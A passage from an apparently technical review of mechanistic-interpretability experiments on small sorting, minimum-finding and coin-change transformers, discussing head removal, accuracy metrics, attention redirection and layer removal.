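The same ambiguity affects results for intact models. Single-stage models trained on 32 numbers scored 89 percent on lists of 32 consecutive integers, yet Gatmiry and colleagues also write that single-stage models are unable to sort such lists. Both statements can be true because the 89 percent is token accuracy, while the ability to sort a list depends on sequence accuracy.

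If errors were independent, the model would get all 31 predictions right in 0.89³¹ of the lists, or about 3 percent. The actual share could be anything from 0 to 89 percent, depending on where the errors fall. Suppose errors depend only on the pair of neighbours involved, so that the model always fails to get from 41 to 42, for example. A vocabulary of 256 has 255 such pairs and 225 possible runs of 32 consecutive integers. If 25 faulty pairs are spread evenly over the range, every run contains at least one, and the model sorts none correctly. If the 25 pairs are side by side in the middle of the range, 170 of the 225 runs avoid them, and the model sorts about three quarters of all runs correctly. Token accuracy is about 89 percent in both cases.

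Gatmiry and colleagues plot performance on longer lists as token accuracy and colour each curve by sequence accuracy after removal, so one figure combines the two measures. For lists of 256 numbers, the inequality allows sequence accuracy to be as low as 0.74 when token accuracy is 0.999. The contrast between single-stage and two-stage models is far larger than this gap and still holds, but the gap matters for judging whether a particular two-stage model sorts long lists reliably.

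### Whether the metric creates the two groups

In the main sorting experiment, sequence accuracy after removal was close to 0 or close to 1, with almost no values in between. An all-or-nothing score can make a gradual difference look abrupt, so the split might be due more to the metric than to the models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* about emergent abilities, which seem to be missing in small language models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. If the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, then the probability p of a correct token rises smoothly. The score on a test that requires L correct tokens in a row is roughly p^L, which stays close to zero for a long time and then rises steeply. They note that errors are not independent, as this formula assumes, but find that it reproduces the published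 curves fairly well.

They tested the argument on OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, with multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they scored whole answers, ability appeared suddenly on problems whose answers had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement looked gradual. This metric counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the right answer. Larger test sets also showed that the small models did better than chance, though they had seemed to fail completely. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, over 92 percent of the abilities that others had classed as emergent occurred under just two metrics, exact match with the correct answer and a multiple-choice score of 1 or 0.

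For sorting, the argument explains only one of the two clusters that Gatmiry and colleagues observed. Suppose the token accuracies of their models after head removal were spread evenly between 0.3 and 1. With 16 predictions per list and independent errors, every model below 0.75 would have a sequence accuracy under 1 percent. These models, 64 percent of the total, would form a tight cluster near zero even though their token accuracies differ widely. But a sequence accuracy above 0.9 requires a token accuracy above 0.993, which fewer than 1 percent of the models would reach. About 35 percent would lie in between. The metric alone can produce the lower cluster, but not a large cluster at 1 with empty space below it. The division into two groups is therefore real, but the tightness of the lower group is not evidence that its models lost the same amount of token accuracy.

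Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reached a related conclusion for intact models in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Their study is the closest parallel because it also compared many seeds. They trained 200 transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two clusters, one with a high share of fully correct answers and one with a low share. To check whether the all-or-nothing score caused the clusters, they also used a continuous measure. They took the largest loss on any single token in each answer, given the correct preceding tokens, and averaged it over all answers. The models still formed clusters. They also partly reset and retrained a small language model 80 times. The clusters in its multiple-choice results remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy, and in some conditions loss revealed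 clusters that accuracy had hidden.

The largest loss per list would suit the removal test well because it distinguishes a model whose worst prediction is slightly wrong from one whose worst prediction is far off. But it does not count errors, so a model with one serious error per list could score as badly as a model with 16. It would therefore have to be reported alongside token accuracy.

Other papers defend emergent abilities against the claim that they are artefacts. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance during training on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) all began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain value. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*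 (2025) disputes that token edit distance suits arithmetic. An answer with a wrong first digit is only one edit away from the correct one but may be off by thousands. The survey also objects to a statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. Four models of increasing size that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would fall short of its threshold for emergence, despite the jump from 20 to 90.

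Newer evidence also supports the other side. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step questions. Scores stayed near zero up to a certain amount of training compute, then rose sharply. Because the last step in one group of questions is a simple division, the study suggests that errors accumulating over the steps caused the apparent jump. In their review, Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported jumps, since sharp transitions also occur in continuous measures and inside the networks. They consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism.

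That question also applies to the removal test. A sharp split in continuous scores would confirm that the models fall into two groups by how much they depend on the second head, but it would not show what the head computes or whether all the models in one group use it in the same way.

### What to report

Anyone who labels a model by removing its second head should report token and sequence accuracy before and after the removal, along with the list length and the number of test lists. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the size of the test set limits how small an accuracy one can detect. If a model sorts none of 500 lists, its true sequence accuracy could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. With 5,000 lists, the limit is about 0.06 percent. This makes no difference to most labels, but it matters for a claim that a model can no longer sort at all.

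The results should cover every seed, because an average can be far from the accuracy of any single model. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn English statements into questions by a rule that the training examples left ambiguous. When sentences favouring the correct rule made up 10 percent of the training data, average accuracy jumped from near zero to 80 percent, but some seeds scored 0 and the others scored between 80 and 100. Similarly, if a removal experiment leaves half of the models with a sequence accuracy of 1 and the other half with 0, the average is 0.5.

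Accuracy by type of input matters just as much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends using continuous scores and separating results by task difficulty before claiming a sudden new ability. In sorting, the obvious way to divide results is by gap, then by current number, since accuracy without the second attention can depend on both. Separate results for random and consecutive lists would show whether a model needs its second head for all sorting or mainly for wide gaps. A table of both accuracies for each of the 40 models in the grid would be enough to identify those on which the two rules disagree.

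## What the two attention heads do in the two-stage sorting models

A two-stage model needs its second head, but it may use the two heads in parallel rather than in sequence. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by forcing single heads to attend to the wrong number, analysing what the second head's attention depends on, and deleting single terms from the residual stream.

In intact two-stage models, the first head attends mainly to the input list when the next number is close to the current one. As the gap grows, more of its attention weight goes to the separator and to numbers the model has already output, which cannot be the next number. The separator may act as an attention sink, a token that absorbs unneeded attention weight. The first head therefore probably contributes little to finding the answer when the gap is wide.

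### Redirecting one head at a time

In the redirection experiment, Gatmiry and colleagues pick a number in the list other than the correct next one, force a head to attend to it, and check whether the model now predicts that number. For the first head, the experiment works like this:

1. Run the model normally and store a₂, the output of the second head.
2. Force the first head to attend to the chosen number, which changes a₁.
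3. Let the rest of the model work with the changed a₁, but give the second head its original input, so that a₂ stays the same.
4. Check whether the prediction has switched to the chosen number.

For the second head, they leave the first layer alone, force the second head onto the chosen number, and make the same check.

Without step 3, changing a₁ would also alter the second head's query, so a switched prediction could have come about through either head. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of the language model GPT-2 small, isolates routes with a similar method, which it calls path patching. The method changes one head's output while freezing all the others, so any remaining effect cannot have passed through another head. In the sorting model, the route around the second head still includes both MLPs. The first MLP presumably has to receive the changed a₁ for the redirection to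 work, since a later test shows that a₁ hardly matters once this MLP has used it.

Gatmiry and colleagues ran the experiment at six gap sizes on 23 two-stage seeds trained on 32 numbers from a vocabulary of 512. At a gap of 1, both heads could change the prediction, and on about 20 percent of the inputs, redirecting either head alone succeeded. The first head had lost much of its influence by a gap of 10, and its success rate was near zero by 20. The main text reports that the second head's rate stayed close to 100 percent at every gap, though an appendix reports that both heads' rates vary across seeds at a gap of 1. If the second head's rate is close to 100 percent at that gap too, the first head's must be about 20 percent, because the second head would also succeed on nearly every input where the first does.

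That is lower than one might expect, given that most two-stage seeds still predict correctly at a gap of 1 without their second head. But redirection is a harder test of the first head than removal, because the first head has to make the model predict a wrong number while the second head still supports the right one. After removal, it only has to find the right number by itself.

Gatmiry and colleagues compare the two routes at small gaps to a vote. In the simplest kind of vote, though, the two redirections could never both succeed on the same input. If the first route adds 4 points to the score of the number it supports and the second adds 6, redirecting the second head works, by 6 to 4, but redirecting the first fails, by 4 to 6. For both to succeed, a redirected head must add more than it normally does. If the forced first head adds 7, it beats the 6 points for the correct number. This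 is plausible because a head forced onto one number no longer splits its weight among several. The joint successes may therefore be partly due to the forcing itself.

Forcing attention can also put a model into a state that never occurs in normal operation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often do this. Even combining two normal states can produce an abnormal one. If all normal states lie within a circle of radius r, taking one coordinate from each of two normal states can give a state up to r√2 from the centre. Such a deviation is harmless if it does not affect later components, but it can also produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

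Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models to test ways of detecting them. Measuring how far the altered state was from normal states worked poorly. Keeping later neurons within their normal range and measuring how much of the effect disappeared worked much better, except when the planted pathway itself stayed within that range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on abnormal activity by this test. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did for one type of intervention on one grammar task. The same check would suit the sorting models. One could redirect a head, hold the neurons of the second MLP within their normal range, and see whether the prediction still switches.

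The redirection results show which routes can control the prediction. Together with the accuracy at each gap size after head removal, they are good evidence that the first head directly affects the prediction only when the next number is close. They do not show whether the second head uses information from the first, because one redirection blocks that connection and the other leaves the first layer unchanged.

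### How a rough answer could help the second head

At average gap sizes, the first head attends to the correct next number about 86 percent of the time and the second about 99.5 percent. The difference matters over a whole list. If a model simply output the number with the most attention, and errors were independent, it would sort about 9 percent of 16-number lists correctly with the first head's attention and 92 percent with the second's. (The models sort every list, so later components must correct the remaining cases.)

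Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the second head does better because the first gives it an upper bound on the next number. Any number in the list larger than the current one will work, because the next number cannot be larger than that. The first head can therefore help even when it attends to the wrong number.

Suppose the model has to sort 310, 120, 262, 250, 275. It has already output 120 and 250, so the correct next number is 262. If the hypothesis is right, the next prediction could come about as follows (the weights are invented):

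1. At the position of 250, the first head puts 70 percent of its weight on 275 and 30 percent on 262. Its favourite is wrong.
2. The first MLP combines this information with the embedding of 250. Its output, m₁, now indicates that the current number is 250 and that the next one is at most about 275.
3. The second head forms its query from m₁. Numbers between 250 and 275 get high attention scores, which rules out 120 and 310.
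4. Within this range, the second head has to prefer 262 to 275 and to 250 itself. It attends to 262, and a₂ carries that number into the stream.
5. The second MLP and the readout turn the result into the prediction 262.

Without the second head, the model would be left with the blend from step 1, in which the wrong number has the larger share.

To see whether the second head's attention fits this description, Gatmiry and colleagues wrote its score as a function of four numbers:

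s(z, x, t, y) = q(z, x) · k(t, y)

Here z is the current number and t is the candidate being scored. The first head attends to the number x at the position of z and to the number y at the position of t. The query q(z, x) is the sum of the first head's vector for x and the embedding of z, passed through the first MLP and multiplied by the second head's query matrix. The key k(t, y) is computed the same way from t and y, using the key matrix. Both computations include the normalization before and after the MLP. The formula assumes that the first head puts all its weight on one number and that the second head uses only m₁.

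The score hardly changes with y but depends strongly on x. For z = 250, a band of high scores appears between z and x, and it widens as x increases. (One sentence in an appendix says the score depends on y instead, but that contradicts the main text and the plotted scores.) The second head therefore uses the first head's output at the current position and hardly uses its output at the candidates' positions. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) also separates the inputs to a later head's query, key and value. Its initial hypothesis was the reverse, that an earlier head matters for the key while the query depends directly on the token.

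The dependence on x is the best evidence that the two heads work in sequence. If they worked only in parallel, the second head's attention would not depend on what the first head attended to.

### How far the second head follows the hint

Gatmiry and colleagues then forced the first head to attend to different values of x and recorded which candidate the second head scored highest. With z fixed at 250 and results averaged over the 23 seeds, the top-scoring candidate usually lay between z and x, and rarely above x. It rose fairly steadily as x increased, but levelled off near 300 however large x became.

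They suggest that the second head follows the hint only up to a point because very distant hints were rare in training. This is consistent with the spacing of the lists, since with 32 numbers from a vocabulary of 512, the mean gap is 15.5 and only about 3 percent of gaps exceed 50, the distance from 250 to 300. Despite the levelling-off, the model can still predict 320 after 250 if the numbers with higher scores are not in the list, because the scores cover the whole vocabulary and a real list contains only a few of its numbers.

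When x is only slightly larger than z, the pattern also breaks down, and the second head's favourite no longer reliably falls between them. This happens when numbers are tightly packed, as in very long lists. The hint therefore doesn't explain well how two-stage models handle consecutive integers. Gatmiry and colleagues propose it for intermediate gaps and use the first head's direct route to explain narrow ones.

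In practice the first head often attends to more than one number, so they repeated the analysis with its weight split equally among two, three or four evenly spaced numbers. The band of high scores remained, even when four numbers spanned a range of 60. Which number the second head scored highest depended mainly on the smallest of these numbers, not on their average. This would be useful for sorting, since the smallest number above z in the list comes next in sorted order, and giving some weight to larger numbers would do little harm.

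A hint should make the second head more accurate by limiting the range of numbers it has to rank. Without a hint, a head has to rank numbers correctly across the whole vocabulary, because the number after 250 could be 251 or 400. With a hint, it only has to get the order right between z and x, which Gatmiry and colleagues call windowed monotonicity. The scores they plot are consistent with this. For a current number of 250, the first head's scores are noisy across the vocabulary, while the second head's are visibly smoother within its range.

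They hypothesize that the hint causes the second head's higher accuracy and that the limited range makes its task easier. Their abstract is somewhat firmer, describing the discovery of a mechanism by which the second layer can use information from the first. The measurements establish that the second head responds to x, but not that the model needs this response to sort. Testing that would require giving the second head's query an uninformative x, leaving everything else unchanged, and measuring sequence accuracy.

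### More candidates in longer lists

A longer list makes accurate attention harder even if the scores stay equally good. Suppose the correct number's score is higher than that of each of the other n − 1 numbers by Δ. Softmax then gives it the weight

1 / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−Δ))

With Δ = 5, this is 0.91 for 16 numbers but only 0.37 for 256. Gatmiry and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Veličković and others showing that softmax attention necessarily spreads out in this way as the number of keys grows. They see the hint as one way to counteract the effect, because numbers outside the range between z and x get low scores and take little of the attention.

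The counts of candidates with a weight above 0.04 only partly support this. In a two-stage model, the second head's count rises from about 1.5 at the training length to about 6 at 16 times that length, faster than the first head's, so the hint does not keep the second head's attention equally narrow as lists get longer. Still, two-stage models whose second head had fewer such candidates at the training length did better on long lists. This correlation was about as strong as the one between performance on long lists and the first head's attention to the input at a gap of 1. Neither correlation shows what causes the better performance. A model with generally sharper attention might have fewer candidates in both heads and do better for that reason alone.

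### Which terms of the stream the model uses

If the second head gets its information from the first MLP, it should still work with m₁ as its only input. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this and two related deletions on the two-stage models in their grid of 40. There are 15 or 17 such models, depending on the accuracy measure.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The second head receives m₁ instead of e + a₁ + m₁ | Sequence accuracy falls by at most 0.05 percent in 13 of 15 models; the other two are outliers |
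| a₁ is missing from the stream once the first MLP has used it | At least 98.5 percent of predictions stay the same in all 17 models |
| m₁ is missing from the final sum at the readout | At least 91 percent of predictions stay the same in 12 models, 2 to 47 percent in the other 5 |

In the first test, accuracy did not change in 12 of the 13 models, and the second head's attention barely changed. Gatmiry and colleagues added up the absolute differences between the old and new attention weights, which gives a distance between 0 and 2. This distance averaged less than 0.03 in each of the 13 models, so on average less than 1.5 percent of the weight moved to other positions. In the two outliers, both with a vocabulary of 1,024, the distances were 0.133 and 0.299. Their second heads also use the embedding or the first head's output directly, and Gatmiry and colleagues left them out of the detailed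 analysis.

This test alone does not show that the second head uses information from the first. The first MLP receives both e and a₁, but its output could give the second head only the identity of the current number. The evidence that information from the first head also reaches the second is that the score depends on x.

The second test shows that a₁ matters almost entirely through the first MLP. When a₁ was removed after that MLP had processed it, 99.9 percent of predictions stayed the same on average. The second head still received m₁, which already contained the information from a₁, so this result is compatible with every model collapsing when the first head's output is missing from the start.

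The third deletion does more damage than the figure of 12 out of 17 suggests. In those 12 models, an average of 97.6 percent of predictions stayed the same. If the changes were independent, about a third of 16-number lists would contain at least one changed prediction. If only 91 percent of predictions stayed the same, nearly four fifths of lists would. Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that these models need only e + a₂ + m₂ at the readout. But they deleted a₁ and m₁ in separate tests, so they are assuming that deleting both at once does no additional damage.

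m₁ could also be important at narrow gaps without this showing in the averages. With 32 numbers from a vocabulary of 512, only 6 percent of gaps equal 1. If the readout needed m₁ only for some of these predictions, deleting it would still leave more than 94 percent of all predictions unchanged. Scoring the deletions separately for each gap size would show whether m₁ matters at narrow gaps.

The five models that need m₁ at the readout include the two outliers from the first test. Four of the five have a vocabulary of 1,024, and the fifth has a vocabulary of 512 and 16-number lists. All five therefore come from the three combinations in the grid with the widest mean gaps, about 30 or more. Wide gaps in training may lead models to use the first layer differently, but two-stage models are more common with large vocabularies anyway, and five models are too few to tell.

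### One label for several mechanisms

The same two-stage model can therefore use its heads differently from one prediction to the next. At a gap of 1, either head alone can lead to the right number in many of the models. At intermediate gaps, the heads probably work in sequence, with the first narrowing the range and the second choosing within it. At very wide gaps, the model relies mostly on the second head, since the first attends largely to tokens that cannot be the answer.

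The models also differ from one another. Some lose accuracy without the second head even at a gap of 1, which suggests that they lack the alternative route. In most, a₂ and m₂ deliver the answer, while at least five also need m₁ at the readout. The removal test labels all these models "two-stage", which correctly describes what they need but does not identify a single algorithm.

### An earlier two-layer sorter

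Gatmiry and colleagues note that their two-stage solution resembles one that Awasthi and Gupta found in 2023. Awasthi and Gupta's models also had two layers and no positional encodings, but had 16 heads per layer and sorted numbers from 1 to 100 with repeats. Awasthi and Gupta compared the residual stream at each position with every token's embedding and readout vector to see which numbers stood out.

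For the input 5, 17, 43, 78, 92, the smallest number, 5, was already visible at the separator after the first attention layer. At the 43 in the output, the first attention layer mostly reproduced 43. After the second attention layer, both 43 and the next number, 78, stood out, and the last MLP suppressed 43. The model thus seemed to use its first layer to find the first number of the output and its second layer to find the later ones.

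The resemblance is that the second layer finds the next number. Awasthi and Gupta did not report an upper bound from the first layer, but their method could easily have missed one. The embeddings and readout vectors together cover only 206 of the stream's 1,024 dimensions, and the first layer could store information for the second in the others.

They also built a two-layer transformer by hand that shows the same pattern, but its first layer helps the second in a different way, by marking each number as belonging to the input or the output. One head in the second layer then counts each input copy of the current number as +1 and each output copy as −1. For the input 5, 5, 9, the total after one 5 has been output is 2 − 1 = 1, so the model outputs another 5. The total is then 0, so the model moves on to 9. The other head finds this next number by looking for the smallest number larger than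 the current one, without any hint.

The construction keeps attention sharp in long lists by multiplying the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the list length. Awasthi and Gupta also tried this in trained models, with an adjustable factor in each layer. Without a helper task, accuracy on lists of 100 numbers rose from 0 to 45.2 percent. Gatmiry and colleagues think the hint counteracts the same spreading of attention, but the scaling addresses it by changing the softmax, without changing the range of candidates.

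The removal test would add little for these models, since their lists contain repeats, which one attention layer without positional encodings cannot handle.

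## Finding a minimum and making change

Gatmiry and colleagues also applied the removal test to two other tasks that one attention layer can do: finding the smallest number in a list and paying out an amount in coins. They used the same two-layer architecture as for sorting. In minimum-finding, the models again fall into two types, but this time the single-stage models perform better on long inputs. In the coin task, many models fall between the two types.

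### The two tasks

In minimum-finding, the model receives 16 integers from 1 to 4,096 and a separator, and has to output the smallest integer. For the input

2210, 877, 3954, 131, 1608, 877, 2999, 412, 3320, 1745, 640, 2871, 95, 3601, 1290, 2436

the correct output is 95. The integers are independent random draws, so the same one can occur twice, as 877 does here. Repeats rule out a single-stage solution to sorting but not to minimum-finding, because the minimum stays the same however many copies a list contains. Gatmiry and colleagues could therefore use this task to compare single-stage and two-stage models on lists with repeats.

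In the coin task, the input is a set of eight different denominations, a separator and a target amount. The model has to subtract the largest denomination that does not exceed the amount, do the same with the remainder, and so on, and output each remainder. With coins of 3, 7, 12, 20, 31, 45, 60 and 88 and a target of 129, the steps are:

1. 129 − 88 = 41
2. 41 − 31 = 10
3. 10 − 7 = 3
4. 3 − 3 = 0

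The correct output is 41, 10, 3, 0. This greedy method does not always find the best way to pay. To make 40, it takes a 31 and a 7, which leaves 2 that no coin covers, although two 20s would work. Gatmiry and colleagues chose it anyway because a one-layer transformer can carry it out.

Sorting, finding a minimum and making change all rely on a similar search. Finding the minimum is the first step of sorting. After outputting 41, a sorting model has to find the smallest number in the list above 41. A model making change for 41 has to find the largest denomination that is no more than 41, then subtract it.

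### Settings that produce both types of solution

Gatmiry and colleagues chose the vocabulary for each task so that models could learn a single-stage solution but some would still use the second layer. Minimum-finding is easier than sorting, and two-stage solutions became reasonably common only with a vocabulary of 4,096 instead of 256. They then looked for an initialization scale at which both types of solution occurred about equally often. They used 0.006 for minimum-finding, after trying values from 0.005 to 0.01, and 0.1 for the coin task.

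The shares of single-stage and two-stage models in these experiments therefore reflect a deliberate choice of settings. Other settings could give very different shares, as they did in sorting.

The choice also complicates comparisons between tasks. The coin models start with weights ten times as large as those of sorting models initialized at a scale of 0.01, so a difference between them could come from the initial weights rather than the task. Comparing single-stage with two-stage models within one task avoids this problem, but the result may hold only for that vocabulary and scale.

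### Two groups or a range

In sorting, removability is close to either 0 or 1. In minimum-finding, the removal also hardly affects some models and makes others fail, but Gatmiry and colleagues describe the split in sorting as the cleanest of the three tasks. In the coin task, removability varies much more continuously from seed to seed. Coin models that rely more on the second layer tend to do better on larger sets of denominations, but this relationship is weaker than the similar one in sorting. Gatmiry and colleagues show the distributions as histograms without counts, so it is hard to say how many coin models lie well away from both 0 and 1.

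A two-way label works badly for models with intermediate removability. A coin model that still gets 60 percent of its answers completely right without the second head has a removability of 0.6. It fits neither label if "two-stage" means a removability near zero and "single-stage" means at least 0.999. A single cut-off at 0.9 gives it the same label as a model at 0.05, but gives different labels to models at 0.89 and 0.91. The share of two-stage models then depends heavily on the cut-off, whereas in sorting the choice of cut-off hardly matters.

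Averaging performance by label also shows only which group does better on larger sets, even if performance improves steadily as removability falls. Plotting performance against removability would show whether the change is steady and how far individual models depart from the trend.

Even the exact value of 60 percent can describe different models. One might make occasional errors on all kinds of amounts, while another might be perfect on most amounts but always fail when the next usable denomination is far below the remainder. Two-stage sorting models resemble the second, since many still predict correctly at narrow gaps without their second head. Reporting results separately by the distance to the next denomination would distinguish the two coin models.

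### How output length affects removability

Removability is a sequence accuracy, so its meaning depends on how many tokens an answer contains. For a minimum, which is one token, removability equals token accuracy, while a sorted list of 16 numbers gives the model 16 chances to make an error. The number of steps varies in the coin task, and with the coins above, a target of 129 takes four steps and a target of 60 takes one.

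Suppose that without the second head, a model for each task gets 80 percent of individual predictions right, and that errors are independent. Removability is then 0.80 for minimum-finding, 0.41 for coin answers with four steps and 0.03 for sorting. Only the sorting model appears to have failed almost completely, even though the damage per prediction is the same. Scores for partly damaged models vary less when outputs are long, because they cluster near zero, so output length could explain some of the difference in spread between sorting and the coin task.

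Coin models can also have middling removability because the number of steps varies. If half of the amounts take two steps and half take six, the coin model in this example gets 64 percent of the short answers and 26 percent of the long ones completely right. Its removability is then 0.45, although it is equally reliable at every step.

Something besides output length, such as the subtraction or the larger initial weights, probably adds to the spread among coin models. Minimum-finding has the shortest output, so partly damaged models should be easiest to see there. Yet Gatmiry and colleagues report two types of solution for that task and more variation for coins.

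One could check this by measuring token accuracy after head removal in all three tasks. If sorting models still form two groups and coin models still vary continuously, output length is not the reason for the difference. One could also score sorting models on only their first output, the minimum of the list, and compare the result directly with minimum-finding.

Hartigan's dip test can help decide whether the values form one group or several. It measures how far a set of values departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. Zhao and colleagues applied it to the losses of their 80 retrained language models in one condition and rejected a single peak with p < 0.001. The test would also suit the coin models' token accuracies.

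### Why single-stage models do better at finding minima

Both types of minimum-finding model are highly accurate on lists of the training length. On longer lists, the single-stage models do better, the opposite of what happens in sorting. Gatmiry and colleagues trace the difference to two kinds of difficult input. Two-stage models lose accuracy when many numbers are close to the minimum, as in a list containing 95, 96, 98 and 101. Single-stage models handle such lists better but do worse than two-stage models on lists with repeated numbers.

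Longer lists contain more of both, so it isn't obvious which weakness should matter more. For random lists with a vocabulary of 4,096, one can estimate how common each difficulty is:

| Numbers in the list | Average count of numbers 1 to 10 above the minimum | Chance that the next larger value occurs more than once |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.2% |
| 256 | 0.6 | 3% |
| 1,024 | 2.5 | 12% |
| 4,096 | 10 | 42% |

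At 1,024 numbers, the minimum has two or three close neighbours on average, but the nearest of them usually occurs only once. Crowding is therefore the more common problem in long random lists, which fits the explanation that Gatmiry and colleagues give. In sorting, it is the two-stage models that cope with crowded numbers, and they do better on long lists. A two-stage label therefore predicts opposite results in the two tasks. Predicting the result for a given model requires knowing what kinds of input it fails on and whether longer lists contain more of them.

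The sorting transformer that researchers found in 2020 to have trouble with close numbers also worked by finding minima. In *Neural Execution Engines*, Yan, Swersky and colleagues trained it on lists of up to eight numbers to repeatedly pick out the smallest number remaining. It sorted fewer than 10 percent of 100-number lists correctly. They then built a model that masks the numbers it has already output, so that these no longer compete for attention, and this model sorted 100-number lists without error.

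### Repeated numbers and the log n condition

Gatmiry and colleagues offer a hypothesis about why repeats are difficult. Suppose the minimum has the attention score a₁ before the softmax, and each of n copies of the next larger value has the score a₂. Since softmax works with exponentials, the minimum gets more weight than all the copies together only if

e^a₁ > n · e^a₂

Taking natural logarithms on both sides and rearranging gives

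a₁ − a₂ > log n

A margin of 3 is enough for 20 copies, since e³ is about 20.1. With that margin, if the list contains only the minimum and copies of one larger number, the minimum gets 67 percent of the weight against 10 copies but only 33 percent against 40. If the minimum occurs m times, the margin only has to exceed log(n/m).

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured such a margin for the mirror-image task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers with one layer and one head to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Average accuracy over all possible lists was 99.92 percent. The attention score rose by 1.236 on average for each unit by which a number was larger. In the list 40, 40, 40, 41, the 41 needs a margin above log 3, or 1.10, to get more than half the attention weight, and the learned margin gives it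 53 percent. That margin would be too small against four copies of 40, which would require 1.39, but a four-number list can contain at most three copies alongside the 41. The head largely copies the numbers it attends to, so the attention weights are a good guide to the output.

A model cannot increase the margin without limit. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that with a finite vocabulary, a head's scores stay within a fixed range. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no item among n can receive more than e^δ / n of the weight. The margin also cannot exceed δ, so e^δ or more copies of a competitor will always match or outweigh a single correct item. In Google's language model Gemma 2B, the difference between the highest and lowest scores averaged 5.69 across heads on an input of about 4,000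 tokens. With δ at that value, about 300 copies would be enough.

Close numbers cause a different problem, because their scores may be too similar or even in the wrong order. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, separated the two problems in networks that had to pick the item with the highest priority from a set. He trained 20 networks on sets of at most 16 items. Each item also belonged to a class, and the networks learned to add a small, fixed offset to the scores of each class. These offsets were a few thousandths of the priority range, too small to matter among 16 items. Among 4,096 items, neighbouring priorities are much closer together than that, so the offsets often put the wrong item first.

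Mohsenvand then replaced the softmax average with the single highest-scoring item, which removes any effect of having many competitors. The networks still picked correctly in only 36.3 percent of sets of 4,096 items, and the offsets alone predicted each network's accuracy to within half a percentage point. His networks did worse than the published results for the same design, so these figures are better evidence of what causes the errors than of how well such networks can perform. They do show that crowding can make a model fail even when the number of competitors has no effect.

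The log n condition explains why repeats require a large margin, but not why two-stage models do worse on crowded lists. If scores simply changed more steeply with value, a model should handle both repeats and close numbers better. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the second layer helps with the finer distinctions that repeats demand, which would explain only the two-stage models' better results on repeats. In their abstract, they attribute these models' failure on long lists to a different form of specialization between the layers, but they leave studying the minimum-finding models more closely to future work. A useful first measurement would be the score margin between the minimum and the next larger value, for each head and at different distances, in both types of model.

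## Sorting with four layers or with several heads

In a model with two layers and one head per layer, removing the second head is the same as removing the second attention layer. In a larger model, removing a head and removing a layer are separate operations, and one can also remove several layers at once. Gatmiry and colleagues trained sorting models with four layers, and others with several heads per layer, to see whether they leave the extra layers or heads unused, as some two-layer models leave their second layer unused.

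### Removing the last layers one after another

The four-layer models have one head per layer, embeddings of length 64 and no positional encodings. They trained for 20,000 steps on lists of 16 numbers from 1 to 128. Gatmiry and colleagues ran the same 50 seeds twice, once with an initialization scale of 0.01 in every layer and once with 0.01 in the first layer and 0.005 in the other three.

To classify a trained model, they zero its attention layers from the end and measure sequence accuracy each time:

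1. Remove the fourth attention layer.
2. Remove the third and fourth together.
3. Remove the second, third and fourth together.

A run of final attention layers counts as removable if accuracy stays at or above 0.999 without it. The model's class is the number of attention layers left after removing the longest such run. If accuracy is 1.000 after step 1, 0.9996 after step 2 and 0.41 after step 3, the last two attention layers are removable but the last three are not, so the model needs two. There are four classes, and a model that needs only its first attention layer is single-stage, as before.

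When all layers started at the same scale, the model needed two, three or four layers, depending on the seed, but never only one. When layers 2 to 4 started at a smaller scale, 14 of the 50 models needed only the first layer. The needed layers were always consecutive, starting with the first.

Removing layers from the end cannot establish that last point because it never removes layer 3 alone, for example. Gatmiry and colleagues add that the fourth attention layer is the only one that can be removed by itself. Taken literally, this means that a model in the two-layer class sorts without layers 3 and 4 but fails when only layer 3 is removed. This is possible because the fourth head normally works on a stream that contains a₃. Without a₃, it may add something that spoils the answer, in which case removing the fourth head too would repair the model. A four-layer model has only 15 sets of attention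 layers that one could remove, so testing all of them would take little compute and would settle the question.

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, ran such a test on four language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They combined neighbouring layers into groups of two and removed every possible set of up to six groups (up to four in the largest model), MLPs included. If c is the increase in loss after a removal, the interaction between groups i and j is

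c(i and j together) − c(i) − c(j)

The interaction is zero if the effects of removing each group simply add up, which they rarely did. For most groups that lay close together, it was positive, meaning that removing both did more damage than the two separate removals combined. It was strongly negative for "critical" groups, whose removal alone more than doubled perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), because a model that has already failed cannot get much worse.

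As in the sorting models, the critical groups were usually the first ones, but the dispensable layers did not form one unbroken run. Whenever Su and colleagues removed four or more groups, the least damaging set consisted of two or three separate runs, and the best unbroken run gave a perplexity 18 to 588 percent higher than that set. When they replaced each removed run with a fitted linear map, the best set became one or two runs. One therefore cannot assume that other models lose their layers in the same order as the sorting models.

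### Extra layers that models do use

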